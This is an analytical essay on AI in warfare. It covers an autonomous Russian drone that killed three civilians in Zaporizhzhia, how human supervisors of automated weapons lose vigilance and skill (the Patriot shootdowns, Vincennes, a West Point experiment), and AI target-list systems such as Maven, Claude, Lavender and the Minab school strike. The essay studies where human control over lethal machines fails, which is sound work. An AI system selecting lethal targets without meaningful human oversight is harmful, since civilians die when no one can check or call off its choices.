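On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small winged Russian drone, crashed near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Three days earlier, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) had reported that Russia was using an autonomous version of the Molniya in large numbers in the region. Russian authorities have not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026).

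The evidence that nobody was steering the drone is fairly strong. Meduza reports that it flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and investigators found small Nvidia computers inside them. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted and held pictures of the terrain for navigation, as well as code listing the kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. However, Ukrainian officials and experts supplied most of this evidence, and the two wrecks they showed to reporters came from other drones.

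Accounts differ on how much the operators chose. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) attributes the choice to the drone. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) says the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". The most specific account, The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), reports that operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station and left it to pick a target there using its training to recognise propane tanks. Meduza describes the same division of work.

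These accounts are compatible if the choice of place is treated separately from the choice of object. The best available evidence indicates that people chose the petrol station and the category of target, propane tanks, and left the drone to choose the individual tank. Castellanos-Jankiewicz likewise writes that the operators programmed the drone to destroy the tanks at a petrol station. None of the accounts describes a drone searching the city for petrol stations.

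| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| To attack this petrol station | People, before launch |
| To aim for propane tanks | People, when they trained and programmed the drone |
| Which tank to hit | Left to the drone, which never reached one |
| How to fly past the buildings nearby | The drone, which failed |
| Whether to call off the attack because people were near | Nobody could, after launch |

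The drone failed to clear a building and exploded before it reached the tanks, so it did not select the three people who died as targets. In Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), it hits a wall and the wreckage kills them. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. "Without a human in the loop" describes the end of the flight well, but it could suggest that people had no part in choosing the target.

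A pilot with a video link might have steered the drone round the building and into the propane tanks, and the explosion could have killed more people. Better recognition would have had the same effect, because the worst decision was probably the human one to attack a petrol station in a city. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, and it becomes a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it brings a definite advantage. A detector that finds propane tanks cannot establish either condition. Anyone weighing the danger to customers and passers-by had to do so before launch, without knowing who would be there when the drone arrived.

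## What happens to the judgement of the people who supervise?

Nobody could call off the drone that flew at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The obvious remedy is to have someone watch the machine who can stop it. Suppose a corporal sits at a screen a few streets behind the platoon's armed vehicle and can cancel any shot. How much this helps depends partly on how months of watching a machine have affected the corporal's judgement.

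### How watching wears people down

The classic account of the problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial plants. Bainbridge observed that designers who consider operators unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks the designers could not automate. People therefore keep the hardest cases but get the least practice, because the machine does everything else. The vehicle might handle a hundred empty crossings by itself, and the corporal's first real decision in weeks might be about a child crouching in a doorway.

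A soldier supervising a machine may not be watching when something goes wrong. According to Bainbridge, vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display attentively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers add alarms to compensate, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Plants also made operators write down readings at intervals, but this did not help much because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

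A supervisor who is paying attention may still not know what is going on. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from a machine in seconds can't do this, so they decide with very little information. A soldier who had walked the street all week might know that the child in the doorway lives there, but the corporal sees a crouching figure and has no background knowledge to help interpret it.

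Skills also fade without practice. Bainbridge noted that experienced operators make a few smooth adjustments where beginners overshoot and correct, and that experienced operators who spend their time monitoring can become beginners again. They then have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. The same could happen in an army, where the first supervisors will have cleared streets on foot but their successors may only have watched machines do it.

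Some recent evidence suggests that trained perception can fade quickly. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When working without the AI, these doctors found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before it was introduced. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so something else may also have changed. But it measured doctors doing their real job, which few studies of lost skill do.

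Supervisors also face Wiener's problem of time. A supervisor who cannot keep up with the computer can only judge whether its results look acceptable. More fundamentally, Bainbridge argued, if engineers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the human's opinion should win when the two disagree. She suggested making the computer work by methods, and at a speed, that a person can follow, even if this is less efficient. That is usually practical in an industrial plant, but often not in a vehicle under fire.

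Finally, people come to trust a machine that keeps being right, and so become less likely to catch its errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

A better machine can still be safer overall, even if its supervisor catches a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose one machine gets 10 shots in every 1,000 wrong, and a wary supervisor catches half of them, so 5 get through. A better machine gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, and its supervisor, who has stopped worrying, catches a tenth of those, so 0.9 get through. The danger is that a commander will assume the second supervisor still catches half the mistakes, and so expect 0.5 bad shots per 1,000 when the real number is nearly twice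 that.

Checking everything is not a solution either. Bainbridge describes a study in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operators still made every decision themselves and checking the computer only added to their work.

### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

Most of these problems occurred together in the Patriot, the air-defence system that the US Army and its allies took to the invasion of Iraq. An operator has to authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft. Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, argued in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode. The Army was delighted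 with the system after the first Gulf War. By Hawley's account, it ignored his advice and went on to reduce the crews' experience and training.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and the navigator. According to the official British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Its criteria covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that a descending jet met them. Friendly aircraft are supposed to answer a coded radio signal, but the Tornado's equipment for doing this had failed without its crew knowing. A second, simpler code might have identified the aircraft, but the battery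 had not loaded it. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew saw little of the wider air picture.

The crew had about one minute. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

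This crew had hardly any evidence that the machine was wrong, and they kept to their rules of engagement, though people often cite the case as automation bias. The misplaced trust lay mainly with the Army, which had built it into the training and then sent the battery out only partly connected. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that the senior people who write standing procedures, rather than the soldiers, are at fault if those procedures require soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants.

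After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until somebody brought it to ready. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the missile destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

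So the precaution that was supposed to restore human judgement gave an ordinary order a meaning that the person giving it did not intend. This is a loss of awareness of what the machine is doing, and a more sceptical attitude to computers would not have prevented it. An officer who distrusted Patriot completely could have given the same order. (An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, which Hawley thought unwarranted.)

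The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, gave context for the two shootdowns. In 30 days, Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. Over the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. Real targets were rare, as in the town with few fighters, so a system that mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. The board concluded that largely automatic operation, suited to heavy missile attacks, had been a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control.

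Tighter control also carries risks. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask. Hawley writes that the restriction in effect took Patriot out of the war, and that it was lucky no more missiles came.

The general in charge of the Army's air-defence school later asked how to establish vigilance at the right time when the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that nobody can sustain such vigilance, and that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He wants longer training built around difficult cases instead of what the Army's inquiry called "rote drills". The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and began teaching crews to question the system.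 But when Hawley wrote, it had not made training substantially longer, and crews still moved on before they became good at the job. Some of the same errors still appeared in tests whenever events departed from the script.

### An airliner in 1988

The usual counterexample is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's AEGIS combat system collected accurate data on the airliner, but the crew's conclusions contradicted it. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that the airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor, while the crew concluded that it was flying at fighter speed and descending to attack.

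The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that follows the mistake step by step. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats and turning hard at 30 knots when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, which military aircraft also used. A crew member picked up an identification signal that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal may have come from another aircraft, because the device that read it stayed pointed at the airfield until somebody moved it by hand, and did not follow the airliner. The crew then labelled the airliner an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the room questioned the label.

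Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire after learning of the contact. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings and kept coming. Near the end, a crew member reported that it was descending, when it was actually climbing past 13,000 feet. Three others agreed, although the investigators couldn't tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

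Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that algorithm aversion can cause deaths. They write that AEGIS correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this identification. The official report doesn't support their account. Crowe wrote that AEGIS "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", that this was still left to human judgement, and that the sensors had given no clear sign that the contact was not an F-14. The crew therefore had no machine identification to reject. They had correct altitude readings but misinterpreted them, probably because they already expected an attack.

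Crowe's recommendations suggest a problem with the displays. After trying a mock-up of the system with the defence secretary, he thought the captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest. He also proposed that the large screen show whether a contact was ascending or descending, which suggests that the crew had to work this out from changing figures during a gun battle.

But he was a senior officer judging his own service, and the report is generous to the crew. Crowe thought it unlikely that the altitude error alone had decided the outcome, though this is hard to test because nobody can know what would have happened if the altitude had been reported correctly. He placed the main responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a fight.

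The two cases support opposite lessons, though less neatly than their labels suggest. The Patriot crew had one minute and accepted a wrong classification that it had little means of checking. The Vincennes crew had less than five minutes and misread the information it could have used to check. A rule such as "trust the machine less" might have saved the Tornado but would not have helped Flight 655. Both crews had too little time and an incomplete picture, and had prepared much more thoroughly for an attack than for a false alarm.

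### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Accidents have too many causes to show how soldiers generally treat a machine's advice. Kahn and colleagues ran what they call the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point decided whether pictures showed friendly or enemy aircraft. The researchers compared them with 702 people from nine countries, all 25 or younger with some university education, who had taken an identical test in 2022.

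Each person learned to tell the two sides' aircraft apart by the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had ten or seven seconds for each picture. In most rounds, the person gave an answer, received advice, and could then change the answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

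| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| … from an algorithm | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| … from a human analyst | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| … from a well-tested adviser | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| … from an adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Automation bias: followed wrong AI advice | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Algorithm aversion: did not follow correct AI advice | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | 44.4% (229 of 516) |

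Cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public. They switched almost twice as often when the adviser had been tested, but whether the adviser was a person or a machine made practically no difference to either group. The last two rows cover only the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the picture showed whether the advice was right. In those rounds, cadets showed less than half as much automation bias as the public, but about the same algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust is better calibrated and suggest that the cadets' education is the reason, though they accept that they cannot prove it.

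The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates of 23% and 14%, twice those in the text. The ratio between the groups is similar either way, so the comparison still holds, but how often people switch is uncertain.

The aversion figures are the weakest part. Cadets should have received correct advice in about half of their 516 rounds, or 258. If 229 of those counted as rejections, cadets turned down correct advice 89% of the time, which is hard to believe of people who got 77% right in practice without help. The count very probably includes cadets who had already given the right answer and kept it when the adviser agreed. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure can't separate distrust of a machine from confidence in one's own first answer. The finding that training doesn't change algorithm aversion therefore has very little support.

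The automation-bias result is more reliable, but it could also be explained by cadets being better at recognising aircraft. Every picture had only two possible answers, so the public's score of 52% in practice was barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, while a cadet who can see the tail and knows what it means has good reason to ignore the advice.

Kahn and colleagues tried to allow for this difference in skill. In a statistical model that adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and knowledge of AI, cadets who received wrong advice still followed it less often than the public did (8.3% of the time against 18.2%). But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, since a person who guesses will get four or more right about 19% of the time. The model can therefore remove only part of the difference. A fairer test would train both groups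 until they were equally good at the task and then give them the advice.

The groups differed in other ways too. The two tests were three years apart, and chatbots became part of daily life in that time. The cadets all attended one American academy, West Point, were mostly male, and had volunteered for a little course credit. West Point also selects its students, so the cadets may have been more careful even before anyone taught them about machines.

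The cadets' response to testing is encouraging, but they were responding only to a description. In the experiment, the "well-tested" adviser and the other one were both right half the time. Relying on a description is sensible when it is true, but the Patriot crews had also heard that their system was reliable.

Most cadets would also have finished the survey before boredom could set in, since half of them completed it within 12 minutes and attention fails after half an hour. The experiment tests how people respond to advice that is in front of them. It does not test what happens when someone stops looking, as the corporal did, or when a machine raises no alarm and mistakes follow. Reviewing a list of recommended targets, as officers have done in the wars in Gaza and Iran, is somewhere between responding to advice and keeping watch over a machine.

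### A little knowledge of AI

The 702 civilians came from a survey of about 9,000 adults, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had used in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* to test whether knowing about AI makes people trust it more. The study combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one score. People with the lowest score changed their answer on an algorithm's advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people who knew a bit, then fell to 16% for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know a little about a subject and believe they understand it, but don't yet see its limits.

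If that is right, a short course on AI could make a soldier's judgement worse before it gets better. The evidence for the curve is only suggestive. The curve tracks how often people switched, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the fall in switching at the top of the knowledge scale could mean better judgement or just more stubbornness. There were also few people at the top, with only 25 of about 9,000 answering both quiz questions about AI correctly. In the later comparison with cadets, knowledge of AI did not help to predict who followed wrong advice, although that model fitted a straight line and could have missed a curve.

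### Trust and blame among several machines

Soldiers will rarely supervise one machine doing one job. The corporal's vehicle has separate programs for planning routes, recognising people and aiming the gun, each with its own error rate. A supervisor should decide separately how much to trust each program, but there are signs that people find this difficult.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use the same simulated AI to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. The AI's accuracy differed between tasks. For every 10 points higher that people rated it at the end of one task, they expected 3 to 4 points more at the start of the next. As results came in, they revised their opinion in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence justified. So if the vehicle's driving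 has convinced the corporal that it is 90% reliable, and a run of mistakes with the gun justifies only 70%, the corporal would come down to about 80%. The participants were civilians doing harmless tasks, but confidence in a machine's driving could plausibly spread to its choice of targets.

Supervisors can also blame the wrong decision for a bad result. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 video-game players commanded a simulated naval battle with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Each minute a player divided up to five aircraft between the two jobs, and the effects of a choice often became clear only several choices later. Scores depended mostly on the timing of the defence. Players did best by sending defending aircraft late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser recommended sending several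 at once as soon as the enemy appeared. After a bad game, many players kept their defence the same and delayed their attack, which affected the score less.

Parakh and Feigh interpret this as blaming the wrong adviser. They inferred the blame from what players changed, and as they acknowledge, the players may just have felt that losing meant they needed to keep more aircraft in reserve. With 26 people playing six games each, it is a small study. But the difficulty it describes is real enough. The British inquiry into the Tornado had the flight recorder, the wreckage and witnesses from two countries, and it found eight contributing factors. A supervisor who has to decide by the next shift which piece of software to distrust will have none of that. (Whom everyone else blames is a separate matter, and it is often the supervisor.)

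### Do soldiers lose moral skill?

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2013 that moral judgement could suffer in a similar way to the skills of spotting things and reacting to them. She draws on Aristotle's view that people learn courage, restraint and fairness through practice rather than from a rulebook. They make choices in real situations, see what follows, and watch others who do it well, until they can recognise what a new situation calls for. If machines take over the choices, she argues, soldiers lose that practice, and eventually nobody is left who could teach recruits or tell when a machine has chosen badly. Schwarz adds that a person who works inside a fast targeting system comes to see the world through its categories. If Schwarz is right, the corporal's moral judgement can weaken even while the corporal approves every shot.

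The argument is plausible, but there is almost no direct evidence for it. No study has followed soldiers who handed over hard choices and measured whether their moral judgement got worse. The existing evidence comes from plant operators and endoscopists, and the analogy with soldiers is imperfect. An endoscopist can learn from a biopsy whether they were right about a growth, but a lieutenant often never finds out whether a choice was right. If practice builds skill mainly through feedback, soldiers may not learn much from making such choices, and so would have less to lose by giving them up.

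Some practice may even do harm. A US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006 found that soldiers who had been through the most combat were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating civilians. These soldiers had also made the most hard choices. The survey can't show that the choices changed them, since fear, anger and the loss of friends come with the same experience, but it counts against the idea that making hard choices is enough to make people wiser. Vallor's point is strongest for practice under good conditions, with experienced people to learn from and time to talk afterwards. An army can provide some of these conditions in training, whatever tasks it hands to machines in the field.

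Measuring the loss would be awkward but possible. The test would have to use choices that the law settles, such as whether medics first treat a lightly wounded friend or a badly wounded enemy. Where there is no agreed right answer, a change in soldiers' choices would not show whether the choices had become better or worse. An army could take two similar groups of medics and give one of them triage software for a year. It could then have both groups work without the software and count how often each broke the law on such choices.

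## What changes when machines draw up the target lists?

American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026, and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Software helped choose the targets, but commanders still made the formal decisions, so there were people in the loop, unlike with the drone in Zaporizhzhia. How much judgement those people still exercise depends on what the software and its designers have settled before anyone sees a target, and on how long there is to check it.

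### From sensor data to a request for approval

A targeting decision-support system first combines information that used to be kept separately, such as drone video, satellite pictures, intercepted radio signals and old intelligence files. Engineers call this data fusion. Suppose a satellite picture shows two trucks behind a building on the lieutenant's street, an aircraft picks up radio traffic from the same block, and a five-year-old file lists the building as a militia headquarters. The software links all three to one point on a map because their positions roughly match. If the radio was in the house next door, the link is wrong, and so is any conclusion the software draws from it.

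The system then estimates how likely it is that the building has been identified correctly and how useful it would be to destroy it. It combines these estimates into a score and ranks the candidates. For those near the top, it works out which aircraft or missiles could reach the place in time and which warhead would do enough damage. An officer then sees an entry with a picture, coordinates, a reason for the attack, a proposed weapon and perhaps an estimate of civilian deaths, and is asked to approve or reject the attack.

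The main American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on it in Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

### What people settle before the list appears

Somebody has to choose the formula that ranks the targets. Suppose the score is the probability that a target's label is right, multiplied by the target's value on a scale of 1 to 10. A suspected command post with a probability of 0.6 and a value of 10 scores 6. An ammunition store with a probability of 0.9 and a value of 5 scores 4.5. The command post ranks higher, although its label is four times as likely to be wrong. An officer who sees only the ranking might well assume that the targets at the top are the most certain.

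This formula also omits civilians, which is equivalent to giving their deaths a weight of zero. An estimate of civilian harm may appear later, but by then the officer is looking at a target the software has already ranked first.

Somebody also decides how far down the list to go. Suppose software scores the men in a city by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Of the 1,000 men with the highest scores, 95% are members, and of the next 4,000, 75% are. A commander who stops after 1,000 names accepts 50 mistakes, while taking all 5,000 means accepting 1,050. The list is then five times as long and contains 21 times as many mistakes. Its overall accuracy of 79% can make it seem tolerable, even though a quarter of the added men do not belong on it.

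The data limit what a reviewer can catch. If an entry gives no date for its evidence, a label from five years ago looks the same as one from yesterday. An officer has no easy way to notice a clinic that nobody entered on the map. A target list also contains only things to attack, so it never includes the option to wait a week or leave a place alone.

### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The best-known figure for how much labour Maven saves comes from a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University. According to Kahn and colleagues, the study found that 20 people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a cell of more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell handled time-critical targets, which may move or disappear before anyone can attack them. Kahn and colleagues also write that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting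 by a factor of 100. This may be the reduction in staff restated as a reduction in time, since 2,000 divided by 20 is also 100.

The comparison doesn't include an error rate for either group or explain what the other 1,980 people did. Losing their work does no harm if they mostly copied coordinates from one computer to another, but if some of them tended to notice when a file looked wrong, the smaller team has lost a check that may never have been in anyone's job description. Cameras and networks also improved a great deal in the twenty years between the two cells, so AI probably doesn't account for the whole difference in size.

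### Language models in the Iran war

Kahn and colleagues write that in the war with Iran, US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Its staff also had Claude, Anthropic's language model, but press reports differ on what it did.

Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026), however, reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers.

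A point of interest can become a target once officers have worked on it, so these reports may describe the same output at different stages. The figure of 1,000 is also close to the number of targets struck that day, so somebody may have confused the two figures. It seems safe to conclude that Claude helped staff find and sort information used to choose targets. None of these reports establishes how many of its suggestions were wrong or how many the officers rejected.

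A single target can have hundreds of pages of intelligence behind it, and a language model can condense them in seconds. But its mistakes are hard to spot. Kahn and colleagues point out that AI errors are now often plausible but false output rather than obvious failures. A summary that omits the date of the last check reads just as smoothly as one that includes it. AI tools also helped assess the damage afterwards, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Defense One (2026). If an assessment relies on the same wrong label as the strike did, the records may list a destroyed school as a destroyed barracks.

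### Gospel and Lavender

Israel used two systems to draw up target lists in Gaza after October 2023. Gospel recommends buildings and equipment to attack, while Lavender identifies people as possible targets. Most of the argument over Lavender has been about how carefully officers checked its output.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the Israeli army's Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that early in the war an officer might spend about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. According to his sources, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found that about 10% were wrong, and used the list anyway. Some also said that the army had accepted the deaths of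 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on one junior militant.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 17 twelve-hour shifts. If 10% of the names were wrong, 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake. This 10% is a share of the people the software flagged, so it already accounts for how rare fighters are in the population. But it applies only to the threshold the army was using when it took its sample. One officer told Abraham that the number of names kept changing as the army moved the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. A lower threshold would probably have led to a higher share of mistakes.

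The Israeli army denied the central claims. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal requirements.

Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, conclude that the claim that officers spent only seconds reviewing each name was "likely incorrect". They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had chosen to accept. But they make this point in a footnote and leave the wider controversy aside, so it doesn't establish what officers did with each name. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and the army has an obvious interest in whether the claim is believed.

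If commanders chose to accept a confidence level of 90%, they accepted that about one name in ten would be wrong before any analyst reviewed the list. The remaining disagreement is only about how many of those mistakes the analysts then caught. If they caught half, 1,850 people were still wrongly listed.

### Seven minutes for each target

Suppose ten reviewers each work one twelve-hour shift and have to deal with 1,000 proposed targets. They have

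10 × 12 × 60 / 1,000 = 7.2 minutes

for each target, with no breaks. The law requires them to do everything feasible to verify that it is a military objective, as Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) stresses, and to weigh the harm to civilians. The times below are invented, but none of them is generous.

| What the reviewer has to do | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Confirm that the coordinates match the building in the file | 3 |
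| Find the date and source of the evidence, and compare it with a recent picture | 10 |
| Search other databases for schools, hospitals and other protected places | 5 |
| Find out who is likely to be there at the planned time | 25 |
| Check the estimate of civilian harm, and look for a smaller weapon or a better hour | 15 |
| Weigh the expected harm against the military advantage | 5 |
| Total | 63 |

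If each target takes 63 minutes to review, ten reviewers can get through 114 in a shift. The army would need 88 reviewers to get through 1,000. With only ten, it has to skip most of the steps in the table or trust that the software has done them. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, partly because AI leaves them less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

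The ten could also divide their time unevenly. If 900 of the targets are simple, such as radar stations in the desert, and take two minutes each, that leaves 54 minutes for each of the other 100. A sensible staff would work this way, and software could help by sorting the simple cases from the hard ones. The risk is that a file with an error in it can look simple. If a database has for years wrongly listed a building beside a known base as military, that building would almost certainly get only a two-minute review.

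These figures do not measure what happened in Iran, where the number of reviewers is not public. Armies also prepare many target files long before a war, so a review lasting minutes on the day of a strike may be only the last of several checks. The earlier checks help only if their findings are still true.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths and tries to name each victim, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Iranian officials say at least 175 died. The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to Air Force Times, on land that was once part of the base.

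The New York Times reported on 11 March that a US military inquiry had, in its preliminary findings, held the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had worked out the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data that still labelled the building as a military target. But a fence built some time between 2013 and 2016 separated it from the base, and satellite pictures showed a sports field, three public entrances and walls painted blue and pink. Intelligence officers are supposed to check older files against newer pictures, and the inquiry had not yet established why nobody did.

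Later reports describe chances that people missed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, summarises a Bloomberg investigation which reported that an analyst had noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. A Los Angeles Times report, relayed by The Decoder, also blames a missed note and unconnected systems. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, says senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets.

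Investigators also considered whether AI was to blame. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably a common human one. Semafor's sources agreed in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The title of Erfan's article blames AI, but the text lists over-reliance on AI as one of three failures, along with old intelligence and deep cuts to the staff who work to protect civilians. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

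Palantir replied that it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

It is unclear how the bypassed warnings fit with the missing flag. Commanders may have seen a warning about this file and overridden it, in which case better software would not have saved the school. Other staff may have seen no warning in Maven and assumed the file was sound, relying on the machine for a check it did not perform. Both could be true, since different people were using different systems.

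On this evidence, the error came mostly from an old file and the people who used it without checking. None of these accounts shows that AI chose the school. The same kind of error happened without AI in 1999, when the CIA used outdated maps and gave the US military wrong targeting data. Planners assumed the agency had verified the site, and the resulting airstrike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade killed three people.

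AI may have contributed indirectly by speeding up the work. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven helped staff do in minutes what used to take hours, and an army that could not prepare 1,000 targets so quickly would have had to attack fewer or start later. Even so, 7.2 minutes is enough time to look at a recent satellite picture and see a sports field, but nobody seems to have had the job of looking. According to the same investigation, Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in a twelve-hour shift would have had 43 seconds for each target.

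Most of these details come from anonymous officials, and the full report could change this account. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the report in April, but Central Command had not released it by early July. Cohen's sources said that leaders had also failed to order the detailed review that the DIA almost always conducts after a notable strike, but a US official said the independent inquiry took the place of this review. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months.

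### More care or more strikes?

Software might have prevented the strike on Minab. A program can compare every label in a database with the latest satellite pictures overnight and list each site labelled a naval base that now has a playground. It can also connect a note in one system with a file in another. Staff freed from moving data between computers could investigate the doubtful cases. This is a strong argument for using AI to look for reasons not to attack, a function an army could buy separately from one that proposes targets.

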